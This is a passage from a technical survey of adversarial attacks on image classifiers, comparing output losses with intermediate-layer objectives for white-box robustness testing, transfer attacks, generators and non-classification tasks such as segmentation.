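In one of the last blocks of Inception-v3, the clean picture was still recognisable after a PGD attack but not after the Feature Disruptive Attack. In a layer-by-layer repeat of the test on VGG-16, the clean content disappeared only in the later layers, and only under the Feature Disruptive Attack. This matters for systems that reuse such features, for example to write captions.

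The reconstructions cover only a few photographs. For a broader measure, Ganeshan and colleagues computed the cosine distance between clean and attacked features for 1,000 images, using the features at the input to the final classification layer. A distance of 0 means the features keep their direction, and 1 means the two directions are perpendicular. The attacks ran for ten steps with a perturbation limit of 8.

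| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Least likely class | Feature Disruptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| PNASNet-Large | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

On the last three networks, cross-entropy disturbs these features almost as much as the Feature Disruptive Attack does. One of them is Inception-v3, the network with the striking reconstructions. It averages each channel over the whole image before classifying it, so these features no longer contain the layout that makes a reconstruction recognisable. The claim that output attacks preserve the clean image therefore holds better for intermediate layers than for the features the classifier receives.

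Later work on intermediate layers supports the view that an attack on the output can leave the original object identifiable from earlier layers. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes classifiers that predict the label from each layer of a network. When an attack on the output makes a car look like a tortoise, the probability of "tortoise" rises only in the very last layers. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that the feature vectors of clean and attacked images have substantially different distributions at every level. The two results are compatible, because features can shift in a way that a statistical test detects and still contain enough information to identify the car.

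The 2024 paper builds a defence from the surviving content by combining the predictions of many layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then designed attacks for this defence. With a limit of 8, they cut its accuracy under attack from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Ordinary output attacks may leave intermediate layers mostly intact, but an attacker can fool those layers too when necessary.

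### Large activations are not enough

Unlike GD-UAP, the Feature Disruptive Attack lowers some activations while raising others. To test whether this matters, Ganeshan and colleagues adapted GD-UAP to single images and ran it with the same perturbation limit of 8 and the same ten steps. The adapted GD-UAP fooled VGG-16 on 99.90 per cent of images, but Inception-v3 on only 82.63 per cent, ResNet-152 on 76.10, PNASNet-Large on 48.20 and Inception-ResNet-v2 on 46.29. The Feature Disruptive Attack fooled all five networks on every image.

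Increasing activations can strengthen the units that support the current label, which would explain the failures. However, GD-UAP was designed for long searches in which the attacker repeatedly halves the perturbation, so ten steps may be too few.

A second experiment isolates the split between the two groups of units more cleanly, because everything else in the attack stays the same. Ganeshan and colleagues replaced the usual threshold for the support set, the mean over the channels at each position, with others, using a limit of 4 and five steps:

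| Threshold | Inception-v3: fooling rate (%) | Inception-v3: old label's new rank | PNASNet-Large: fooling rate (%) | PNASNet-Large: old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at each position | 100 | 693 | 99 | 521 |
| Mean of the whole layer | 100 | 663 | 99 | 516 |
| Median at each position | 95 | 157 | 100 | 515 |
| Median of the whole layer | 85 | 123 | 73 | 22 |
| Variance of the whole layer | 47 | 19 | 51 | 14 |

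With a poor threshold, the attack fails on about half of the images. The median may do badly because a ReLU often sets more than half of a layer's activations to zero. The median is then zero, and no units lie below it for the attack to raise. The variance is a squared quantity, so it has no natural meaning as a threshold for activations. An activation attack on a single image thus depends heavily on guessing well which units support the label, even though its loss does not include the label.

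### Defences that alter the image

Some defences process the image before classifying it, to try to destroy the perturbation. Ganeshan and colleagues tested eight of them on three networks. The defences include blurring filters, JPEG compression, coarser colours, random resizing, and "quilting", which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images.

The Feature Disruptive Attack has a large advantage over cross-entropy only when the attacker may change the image a lot. With a limit of 8 on the change, it had a higher fooling rate in 13 of the 24 comparisons. With a limit of 16 and twice as many steps, it had a higher rate in 23. On Inception-ResNet-v2 with JPEG compression, for example, it fooled the network on 96.18 per cent of images at the larger limit, against 79.82 per cent for cross-entropy.

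The margin attack did much worse, at 31.83 per cent in the same test, probably because its floor of zero leaves examples just across the class boundary. Ganeshan and colleagues did not test a lower floor.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training changes the network itself. The first ImageNet networks trained this way learned from adversarial examples made in a single step, and their designers claimed resistance only to attacks of one or two steps. The table gives the percentage fooling rates on two such networks, with a perturbation limit of 8.

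| Steps | Inception-v3: cross-entropy | Inception-v3: Feature Disruptive Attack | Inception-ResNet-v2: cross-entropy | Inception-ResNet-v2: Feature Disruptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.45 | 9.14 | 6.02 | 5.02 |
| 2 | 88.45 | 86.45 | 66.77 | 72.79 |
| 5 | 97.89 | 99.70 | 91.27 | 99.70 |

Two more networks, trained on adversarial examples made against other models, show a similar pattern with one and two steps. For five steps, all twelve figures for the Inception-v3 version are identical to those for the Inception-ResNet-v2 version in both the paper and the supplement, so at least one row is a copying error.

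The ranking begins to change on a ResNet-50 trained to compute similar logits for a clean image and its attacked version. With a perturbation limit of 8 and five steps, the margin attack fooled the network on 87.15 per cent of images, the cross-entropy attack on 85.04 and the Feature Disruptive Attack on 80.02.

The ranking reverses on a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD examples, a stronger defence. With a limit of 8 and ten steps, the margin attack changed the label on 29 per cent of images, cross-entropy on 20, the least-likely loss on 13 and the Feature Disruptive Attack on 7. With a limit of 16 and 20 steps, the margin attack reached 70 per cent and the Feature Disruptive Attack 32. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, both attacks changed the label on every image at either limit.

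One likely reason is that training with PGD examples makes the features harder to move, so the Feature Disruptive Attack, which doesn't aim at any class boundary, is less likely to cross one. When it did succeed, the new label had ranked lower before the attack, at 3.72 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.00 for the margin attack.

Even the margin attack's 29 per cent makes such networks look much more robust than they are. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used the same limit to attack a CIFAR-10 network trained with the same defence. Its accuracy fell from 87.14 to 44.04 per cent, so the attack made the network misclassify about half of the images it had classified correctly.

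### AutoAttack and its losses

Croce and Hein call their test AutoAttack. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail:

1. The first is a version of PGD that raises cross-entropy and chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops improving.
2. The second uses the same search with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
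3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to each of nine wrong classes, which it approximates as flat, much as DeepFool does.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps changes that improve the attack. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

In its basic form, the DLR loss is

−(z_c − maxᵢ≠c zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of (5, 3, 1) it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and for (50, 30, 10) it is again −0.5. With cross-entropy, by contrast, the larger logits make p_c round to exactly 1, and the gradient vanishes. A defence can therefore look strong merely because its logits are large.

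This happened repeatedly in published work. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48 per cent accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0 per cent under DLR. Another had 79.67 per cent under cross-entropy and 41.16 per cent under DLR. For 48 of 49 defended networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

All four attacks work from the network's output, and none has a term for internal activations. That suits the test, which checks only whether some small perturbation can change the label.

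### LAFEAT

Internal layers can still help to find such a perturbation. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) showed that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks remain easy to disturb, and used this for an attack about as strong as PGD. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, built a stronger one:

1. The attacker attaches a small classifier to each residual block. It averages every channel over the picture and computes one logit per class from the averages. The attacker trains these classifiers on the original training images and leaves the network's own weights unchanged.
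2. The attacker tries each block in combination with the output and keeps the one that gives the strongest attack, usually the second-to-last block.
3. The attacker divides each set of logits by the lead σ of the true label over its strongest rival and mixes them: z = β · z_out/σ_out + (1 − β) · z_block/σ_block.
4. The attacker takes signed steps that raise the cross-entropy of the true label in this mixture. When the block's classifier is already wrong, β becomes 1 and only the output counts.
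5. The attacker repeats the search with other values of β, and then with each wrong class as a target.

Dividing the logits by the gap between the two largest solves the problem of large logits. Both (5, 3, 1) and (50, 30, 10) become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), where cross-entropy has a usable gradient.

Unlike the Feature Disruptive Attack, LAFEAT changes activations only in directions that lower a classifier's confidence in the true label, so it applies a confidence objective inside the network.

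Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT on 20 defences for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100, and it reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 24. The difference was only 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points on 12 of the CIFAR-10 defences and 0.22 to 2.26 points on the other eight. Many of those eight had resisted PGD without being robust. One kept 73.13 per cent accuracy under PGD, but 36.45 per cent under AutoAttack and 35.24 per cent under LAFEAT.

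The internal layers account for only part of this. LAFEAT also includes the rescaled loss, shrinking steps and multiple targets. The full attack beat AutoAttack on all 14 defences tested. Without the internal layer, it beat AutoAttack on nine, and removing any one of the other three components reduced the count to seven or eight. But Yu and colleagues also found that adding the internal layer lowered average accuracy more than adding any other component. Both findings could be true if the layer helps a lot against a few weak defences and very little against the rest. On a network that Yu and colleagues adversarially trained themselves, using internal layers lowered accuracy from 41.21 to 41.05 per cent.

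They also attacked internal classifiers alone, and found that disturbing an early block often changed the final label in defended networks. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, however, reports that attacks on the middle layers of its networks do not fool later ones. How far damage spreads therefore seems to depend on the network and its training. In *LAFIT* (2024), Yu, Gao and Xu again used internal features to evaluate defences.

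### What robustness tests use today

AutoAttack has remained the standard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a public ranking of defended networks that now covers more than 120 models. The ranking also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and records the lowest accuracy found for each network.

Recent work still relies on output losses. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses three of AutoAttack's components and leaves out FAB as too weak to affect the results. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) propose a search that uses less compute, starts with cross-entropy, and is nearly as strong as the targeted version.

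Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, introduced a new output loss, the probability margin p_max − p_c, where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. Its gradient is

p_c · ∇(−log p_c) + p_max · ∇(log p_max),

so the attacker lowers the true label and raises its strongest rival, each in proportion to its current probability. On 29 highly ranked networks from RobustBench, this loss left a lower accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin in the same search. For the top CIFAR-10 network, the figures under PGD were 71.76 per cent for the probability margin, 71.94 for the logit margin, 72.03 for DLR and 73.98 for cross-entropy.

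Xie and colleagues then combined two attacks that use output losses. The combination beat AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points, in about a quarter of the time. This improvement is close to LAFEAT's on the sturdier CIFAR-10 defences, so attackers can get gains of this size without using internal layers.

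## Which objective transfers better to an unseen model?

A transfer attack optimises an image against a surrogate network, without using the target network. With most losses, the attack fools the surrogate almost every time but fools other networks much less often. In the 2026 transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a basic iterative attack using cross-entropy fools its ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6 per cent of images, VGG-16 on 36.5 per cent and a vision transformer on 7.5 per cent.

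### The shared-features hypothesis

The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar data learn similar features in their middle layers and differ more in their last layers, where they turn those features into labels. The gradient of an output loss passes through all the layers, so the perturbation can overfit to peculiarities of the surrogate's last layers that the target doesn't have. The gradient of a loss at a middle layer doesn't pass through the last layers.

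Inkawhich and colleagues based the Activation Attack on this idea and stated the assumptions it depends on. First, disturbing the features must change the label. Second, the two networks must have learned similar features, so that disturbing them in one disturbs them in the other. A targeted attack also needs the classes to lie in similar directions in both feature spaces. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that nobody can measure exactly which features a layer has learned, so they test the second assumption indirectly, by checking whether the attack transfers. This is weak evidence for shared features, because an activation attack could also transfer for other reasons.

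### The Intermediate Level Attack

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts from a finished output-loss attack and increases its effect at one layer. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, describe the following procedure:

1. The attacker makes an ordinary adversarial example x′, for instance with ten signed steps on cross-entropy.
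2. At one layer of the surrogate, the attacker records the shift v = a(x′) − a(x), which serves as a guide.
3. The attacker returns to the clean image and takes ten new signed steps that maximise v · (a(x + δ) − a(x)), clipping δ to the size limit after each step.

The size limit applies only to the pixels, so the shift in a hidden layer can grow without making the perturbation more visible. The attack also has to keep that shift roughly in a direction known to cause errors, because the weakness of random noise shows that size alone is not enough.

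Suppose the guide is the shift v = (3, 1). A perturbation that doubles it to (6, 2) scores 3 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 20. One that produces the shift (8, −1) scores 23, so it ranks higher under ILA, although its cosine with the guide is only 0.90. A second version of the loss weights size and direction separately. With the best settings for each, this version lowered the accuracy of three target networks by a further 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points, but the best weight differed between networks.

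The table shows each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after attacks crafted on ResNet-18, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. SENet-18 is similar to ResNet-18 but also rescales its channels. All the networks classify about 95 per cent of clean images correctly. The momentum attack raises cross-entropy using signed gradient steps with momentum.

| Target | Momentum attack, 20 steps | Momentum attack, 10 steps, then ILA | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack, then ILA |
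|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet-18 | 33.8 | 30.6 | 85.4 | 41.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.1 | 30.4 | 84.4 | 41.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1 | 37.7 | 90.6 | 57.3 |

ILA improves the momentum attack by 3 to 7 points for the same total number of steps. The much larger gain over Carlini and Wagner's attack probably has little to do with layers, because that attack minimizes the perturbation needed to fool the surrogate, whereas ILA uses the whole size limit. The last two columns seem to come from only 96 images, since every figure in them is a multiple of 1/96.

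Huang and colleagues also tested ILA on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of about 15 out of 255. After TAP, which adds feature distances to cross-entropy, Inception-v4 still classified 36.3 per cent of images correctly. When ILA used TAP's result as its guide, this fell to 15.2 per cent. On Inception-ResNet-v2, accuracy fell from 40.7 to 20.1 per cent. TAP alone was stronger than an output-loss attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, which left accuracies of 50.2 and 54.6 per cent respectively. However, Huang and colleagues had to write their own version of TAP because its code was not public.

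### Finding the best layer

The attacker can choose a layer for ILA without access to the target. Huang and colleagues run the attack once for each layer and measure the ratio of the new shift to the guide at every layer of the surrogate. Attacking an early or middle layer tends to produce a peak in this ratio, and they choose the latest layer that produces one. For three of four surrogates, this rule picked the best layer for every target. For GoogLeNet, another layer would have lowered a target's accuracy by up to 7 points more.

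They explain the advantage of middle layers by two opposing effects, one of which is that the guide improves with depth. To show this, they estimated the ideal direction with a perturbation that fools four networks at once. The cosine between the guide and this direction rose from early to late layers. When they used the four-network perturbation as the guide, attacks on early layers improved a lot, while attacks on late layers hardly improved.

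The second effect comes from the shape of the class boundary. ILA in effect treats the boundary as flat, an approximation that becomes more accurate towards the output because fewer non-linear steps remain. But in the last layers, the surrogate's boundary is probably flatter than those of other networks, so the attack fits the surrogate too closely. To test this, Huang and colleagues added three layers to the end of ResNet-18. Transfer from the late layers declined less when the added layers contained non-linear functions. This supports the idea that the last layers cause overfitting, but it doesn't show that the middle layers of different networks contain the same features.

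Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, suspected that the guide itself overfits. They found that ILA transferred better with a guide from about ten steps of the output-loss attack than with one from 100, although more steps helped when they used the output-loss attack on its own. Their method therefore uses every step. It fits a weight vector w so that w · (a(xₜ) − a(x)) predicts the loss at step t, and then maximises the same product for the new perturbation. The fitting turns out to matter little. With very strong regularisation, w is proportional to

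Σₜ lossₜ · (a(xₜ) − a(x)),

the sum of all the shifts, weighted by their losses. This version fooled four CIFAR-100 networks on 79.38 per cent of images on average, compared with 79.55 for the best-tuned regression.

### Direction against size

In the example above, ILA gave a higher score to a longer shift that had turned away from the guide. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, measured how such a turn affects transfer. They compared feature shifts of various sizes and directions on two VGG-19 networks with identical early layers and different later ones. Increasing the size of a shift in the guide's direction raised the loss on both networks. Among shifts with the same ILA score, those that turned further from the guide raised the target's loss less. ILA's shifts had a cosine of about 0.90 with the guide, and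 they raised the target's loss less than shorter shifts that followed the guide exactly.

An attacker can't simply extend the guide, because there may be no permitted change to the pixels that produces the longer shift. Li and colleagues' solution, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), weakens the shift during the search. The attacker maximises the cross-entropy that the later layers compute from the features

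a(x) + (a(x + δ) − a(x)) / γ.

With γ = 10, the later layers receive only a tenth of the shift, so the attacker must find a direction that raises the loss even at that reduced strength. The target model then receives the full perturbation. This is still a confidence objective because the loss depends on the output and the label, but the attacker computes it from modified features.

The next table gives success rates for attacks created using ResNet-50, with 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 8. The 13 target models include another ResNet-50 and four vision transformers. ILA++ is a later version of the 2020 method, and NAA weights units by their estimated contribution to the output.

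| Attack | All 13 targets (%) | Four vision transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack on cross-entropy | 22.4 | 4.3 |
| With momentum | 28.6 | 6.7 |
| With random resizing and padding | 46.9 | 13.2 |
| NAA | 46.4 | 10.3 |
| ILA++ | 47.0 | 14.3 |
| ILPD | 57.1 | 23.5 |

NAA and ILA++ beat the first two attacks by a wide margin, but they don't clearly beat cross-entropy with random resizing. ILPD beats all of them. It also adds random noise to the image at each step, which the simplest attacks in the table don't, so weakening the shift doesn't account for all of its lead. Combining ILPD with random resizing raised its average to 63.2 per cent, measured without the second ResNet-50.

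The same work suggests another reason why activation attacks transfer. By the chain rule, the gradient of an output loss is the product of a part from the layers before the chosen layer and a part from the layers after it. An output-loss attack recomputes both at every step. ILA keeps the later-layer part fixed at roughly its value on the clean image, and NAA does much the same. In tests on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, the gradients of surrogate and target grew less alike after the first few steps of an output-loss attack. Fixing the later-layer part may prevent some of this divergence. To find the source of the divergence, Li and colleagues replaced parts of the surrogate's later-layer gradient with the target's, and transfer improved markedly. They didn't test the early layers this way because they assumed that different networks share them.

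ILPD also works at almost any depth. On ResNet-50, its average success rate was above 53 per cent at each of the first eleven positions, including 53.1 per cent at the first layer. The network has computed few of its features by that layer, so ILPD's success there can't depend on shared middle-layer features in the way the hypothesis describes.

### Targeted attacks and depth

Making an unseen network predict a chosen class is much harder than making it predict any wrong class. The Activation Attack moves an image's features towards those of an image from the target class. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to about 18 out of 255, perturbations made on DenseNet-121 caused ResNet-50 to predict the target class in 75.1 per cent of cases, compared with 42.5 per cent for a momentum attack on the output. With VGG-19 as the source network, the rates were 55.6 and 37.7 per cent.

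On ImageNet, the Activation Attack caused errors on 80.6 per cent of images, compared with 47.8 per cent for the momentum attack, but it reached the target class in only 2.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent. Inkawhich and colleagues concluded that ImageNet networks, which are less accurate than CIFAR-10 networks, are less similar to one another in how they arrange their classes. They also found that the classes were poorly separated at every layer of the ImageNet surrogate, so moving towards one picture of a class may not lead to the region where most of that class lies.

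The Feature Distribution Attack avoids relying on a single picture, because its auxiliary networks estimate the probability of the target class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, trained the auxiliary networks for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and attacked with a limit of 16. Each cell gives the error rate, followed by the rate of reaching the target class, in per cent:

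| Surrogate and target | Momentum attack on the output | Feature Distribution Attack | Same, also lowering the original class | Same, also increasing the feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | 48.6 / 1.4 | 64.9 / 15.5 | 91.9 / 21.7 | 81.2 / 29.0 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 45.5 / 2.2 | 64.3 / 18.1 | 91.9 / 23.4 | 81.7 / 30.9 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 44.3 / 2.9 | 56.4 / 12.6 | 87.3 / 15.9 | 82.6 / 24.3 |
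| ResNet-50 to VGG-19 | 46.7 / 1.3 | 54.6 / 6.9 | 85.3 / 10.2 | 78.9 / 15.9 |

Even with a weight of only one millionth, the feature distance adds 9 to 14 percentage points to the rate of reaching the target class, probably because the attack normalises its gradient before taking signed steps. Once the estimated probability of the target class is close to 1, its gradient almost vanishes, so even a tiny second term can determine the direction of the remaining steps.

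For both attacks, the best layer depends on the surrogate. The Activation Attack transferred best from late layers of the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121, middle layers of VGG-19, and early and middle layers of the ImageNet DenseNet-121. The Feature Distribution Attack transferred best from layers around the middle of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. Attacks on the earliest layers caused many errors but seldom reached the target class, while attacks on the last layers strongly affected the surrogate's final features but not necessarily the target's. Inkawhich and colleagues compared the class probabilities estimated at each layer with the surrogate's output and found that agreement rose sharply just after the best layer. They take this as the point where features change from task-specific to network-specific.

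That fits the hypothesis, although the CIFAR-10 results show that the change does not have to happen in the middle of a network. The choice of surrogate also mattered. In a smaller test with ten classes, even the best version of the Feature Distribution Attack reached the target class in only 2.3 per cent of cases with VGG-19 as the surrogate, compared with 34 per cent with DenseNet-121.

### The effect of the baseline

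Whether an activation objective appears to transfer better often depends on which output-loss attack it is compared with. Ganeshan and colleagues tested the Feature Disruptive Attack with two surrogate models, each against two target models. All the attacks took ten steps of size 2 under a perturbation limit of 16. The figures are fooling rates in per cent.

| Surrogate | Target | PGD on the margin | PGD on cross-entropy | Momentum attack on cross-entropy | Feature Disruptive Attack |
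|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 37.3 | 68.1 | 90 | 90.9 |
| VGG-16 | PNASNet-Large | 30.3 | 65.6 | 88 | 85.3 |
| ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | 20.6 | 32.5 | 61 | 56.6 |
| ResNet-152 | PNASNet-Large | 15.8 | 25.7 | 52 | 44.1 |

The activation attack scores 18 to 24 points higher than PGD. It leads the momentum attack by one point in the first row and trails it by 3 to 8 in the others. Adding momentum while keeping the same output loss therefore helps about as much as switching to this activation loss. Ganeshan and colleagues describe the activation and momentum attacks as on par and note that momentum was designed for transfer. They did not report results for their own attack with momentum, which would have been the closest comparison.

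The Activation Attack and the Feature Distribution Attack both use momentum and still beat a momentum attack on the output, so the same objection doesn't apply to them.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark partly because they found that many papers had compared new methods with weak baselines. Its shared settings are 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a perturbation limit of 16 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps of size 1.6. The surrogate is normally ResNet-50, and attacks with a new loss use momentum unless they have their own search procedure.

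The table averages the success rates on three unseen convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and on four vision transformers, two of which, Visformer and PiT, are partly based on convolutional designs. It leaves out the surrogate, which the benchmark includes in its averages.

| Attack | Where the loss is | Convolutional networks (%) | Vision transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
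| Basic iterative attack | Output | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| Momentum attack | Output | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| ILA | Inner layer | 55.6 | 25.1 |
| FIA | Inner layer | 59.1 | 24.7 |
| NAA | Inner layer | 52.8 | 31.2 |
| BFA | Inner layer | 90.4 | 73.5 |
| P2FA | Inner layer | 93.2 | 69.5 |
| MEF | Output | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| L2T | Output | 93.3 | 79.6 |
| OPS | Output | 98.7 | 94.8 |

ILA, FIA and NAA beat the plain momentum attack on convolutional networks, but by less than 10 points. FIA weights units by the gradient of the label's logit, and most of the progress since then has come from better weights. BFA calculates its weights from images along the path of an attack and treats features that support the label differently from those that oppose it. P2FA repeatedly changes the features according to their importance, then looks for pixels that produce them.

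Attacks that use output losses have improved just as much. MEF searches for a perturbation that still works after small changes, using gradients from points around the current image. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, and OPS combines transformations with random perturbations. All three do better than BFA and P2FA on vision transformers. OPS also clearly leads on convolutional networks, where MEF and L2T are about level with P2FA. On images cleaned by DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations, OPS succeeds in 88.9 per cent of cases and BFA in 26.0 per cent.

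These results show that an attacker can get excellent transfer without an activation loss, provided the search doesn't depend too closely on one image and one set of weights. They don't prove that an output loss is the better objective. Wang and colleagues warn against direct comparisons between categories, because an attacker could combine an activation loss with the transformations in L2T or OPS. They didn't test such combinations. They also note that many recent attacks compute gradients on several copies of the image, which takes more computation than a plain momentum attack.

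Vision transformers are harder targets for most of these attacks. P2FA's success rate is 97.9 per cent on VGG-16, 86.0 per cent on Visformer and 43.7 per cent on ViT, the plainest transformer in the test. The surrogate's features seem to transfer better to transformers that resemble convolutional networks, although output-loss attacks such as MEF show a similar pattern.

### Logit losses and feature mixing

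For targeted attacks, the benchmark allows 300 steps. The table gives the rate of reaching the target class, averaged over the same unseen networks:

| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate (%) | Convolutional networks (%) | Vision transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the target's logit | 57.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 |
| Logit margin | 56.5 | 20.0 | 10.2 |
| Fine-tuning in feature space (FFT) | 97.3 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
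| Clean feature mixup (CFM) | 99.1 | 54.7 | 42.4 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 82.8 | 73.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the logits, but their results support this only for CFM. FFT, which strengthens features of the target class and suppresses those of the original class at a middle layer, transfers less well than either logit loss. Poor transfer is only part of the plain logit attack's problem, because it reaches its target on only 57.2 per cent of images even on the surrogate.

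CFM randomly mixes the attacked image's features with those of other, clean images. It changes the features that later layers receive rather than measuring them in the objective, so it is more like ILPD than the Activation Attack. The perturbation has to work despite the mixed-in features, so it can't rely as much on details of the surrogate. L2T gets even better results by transforming the image before it enters the network.

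CFM and L2T reach the target class in fewer than 3 per cent of cases against four of the benchmark's five defences, including adversarial training. OPS succeeds in 36 to 49 per cent of cases against the same four. The fifth defence, a denoising network called HGD, offers far less protection against CFM and L2T, which succeed in 54.2 and 86.8 per cent of cases respectively.

### Generators

Some attackers use the surrogate to train a generator, which then computes a perturbation for each image in a single pass. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi compared five such generators, all trained against VGG-16 with a perturbation limit of 10. They tested them on 5,000 images and 41 ImageNet networks, whereas earlier work had tested only a handful of networks. The figures are average fooling rates in per cent.

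| Generator | Loss | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Cross-entropy | 59.2 | 16.0 | 27.2 |
| CDA | Cross-entropy of the change in logits | 60.9 | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| BIA | Cosine at a middle layer | 64.8 | 18.9 | 32.7 |
| LTP | Distance at a middle layer | 71.5 | 15.5 | 35.4 |
| NAT | Distance in one channel of that layer | 84.0 | 25.0 | 53.6 |

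Moving the loss from the output to a whole middle layer helps on convolutional networks but makes little consistent difference on other networks. LTP does worse than both output-loss generators on transformers. In the 2026 benchmark, however, LTP does better than CDA, averaging 78.9 per cent on the benchmark's four transformers compared with 60.8 for CDA. The benchmark uses a larger perturbation limit and different transformers, so the advantage of a middle-layer loss on transformers seems to depend on the setting.

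NAT's gain from attacking a single channel is larger and appears in all three groups. Nakka and Alahi attribute it to the attack's focus on one channel, since attacks on a whole layer mostly disturb a few similar channels. One of NAT's generators was the best of 40 on 23 of the 41 targets, which suggests that many networks react to the same texture. If the attacker can try ten generators and needs only one to succeed, the rates rise to 93.9, 44.9 and 74.1 per cent.

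The way the channels were selected probably inflates NAT's results. Nakka and Alahi ranked the generators by how often they fooled DenseNet-121, which is also one of the 16 convolutional targets. BIA and LTP used another network only to choose a layer. Selecting the channels with VGG-16 itself lowered the results by no more than about two points, but that was with an attacker who could try 40 generators on each image. The ranking hardly matters in that setting, so the test doesn't show how well the top-ranked generator alone would do.

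Middle-layer losses have their clearest advantage when the target has learned different classes from the surrogate. Nakka and Alahi tested the same ImageNet-trained generators on nine networks that distinguish bird species, car models or aircraft types. The networks' average accuracy on clean images was 90.8 per cent. The output-loss generators GAP and CDA reduced it to 69.8 and 70.7 per cent, while the middle-layer generators BIA, LTP and NAT reduced it to 50.9, 50.1 and 40.9 per cent. The shared-features hypothesis predicts this result, because the surrogate's output classes no longer match the target's, but its textures and shapes may still be relevant. However, all nine networks derive from ResNet designs, so the test varies the classes much more than the architecture.

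## What can be attacked when the model outputs no class label?

Many vision networks produce something other than one label per picture. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, a depth network estimates how far away each point is, and a captioning model writes a sentence. An attacker who wants to lower the network's confidence needs a new loss for each of them. For segmentation, the attacker can add up the cross-entropy of all the pixels. A depth network outputs a distance, so there is no probability p_c to lower. For a model that writes text, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, give the usual loss as

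−log p(y | x + δ, t),

where t is the text that accompanies the image, such as a question, and y is the expected answer. The attacker has to supply both, and they change with the task. In tests with a perturbation limit of 4, images optimised to spoil captions did little harm to question answering, and the reverse.

An activation loss can be used even when a network outputs no class label, because the network still has internal layers. Mopuri and colleagues ran GD-UAP on classifiers, segmentation networks and depth networks with the same loss and optimiser settings.

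### The generalised fooling rate

The ordinary fooling rate counts changed labels, so it can't measure success on these tasks. Mopuri and colleagues replace it with the generalised fooling rate. Let M be a measure of how well two outputs agree, on a scale from 0 to R. Then

GFR(M) = (R − M(ŷ_δ, ŷ)) / R,

where ŷ is the network's output for the clean image and ŷ_δ its output for the perturbed one. The correct answer does not enter into it. If M is the share of images with the same predicted label, the formula gives the ordinary fooling rate.

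For segmentation, M is the mean intersection over union (IoU). The IoU of a class is the number of pixels that both maps assign to it, divided by the number that at least one map assigns to it. The mean gives every class equal weight, regardless of its size. Suppose the network labels six pixels of a ten-pixel image "background" and four "dog", and a perturbation turns two of the dog pixels into background. The IoU is then 6/8 = 0.75 for background and 2/4 = 0.5 for dog, so the mean is 0.625 and the generalised fooling rate is 37.5 per cent, although only 20 per cent of the pixels changed.

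### Segmentation

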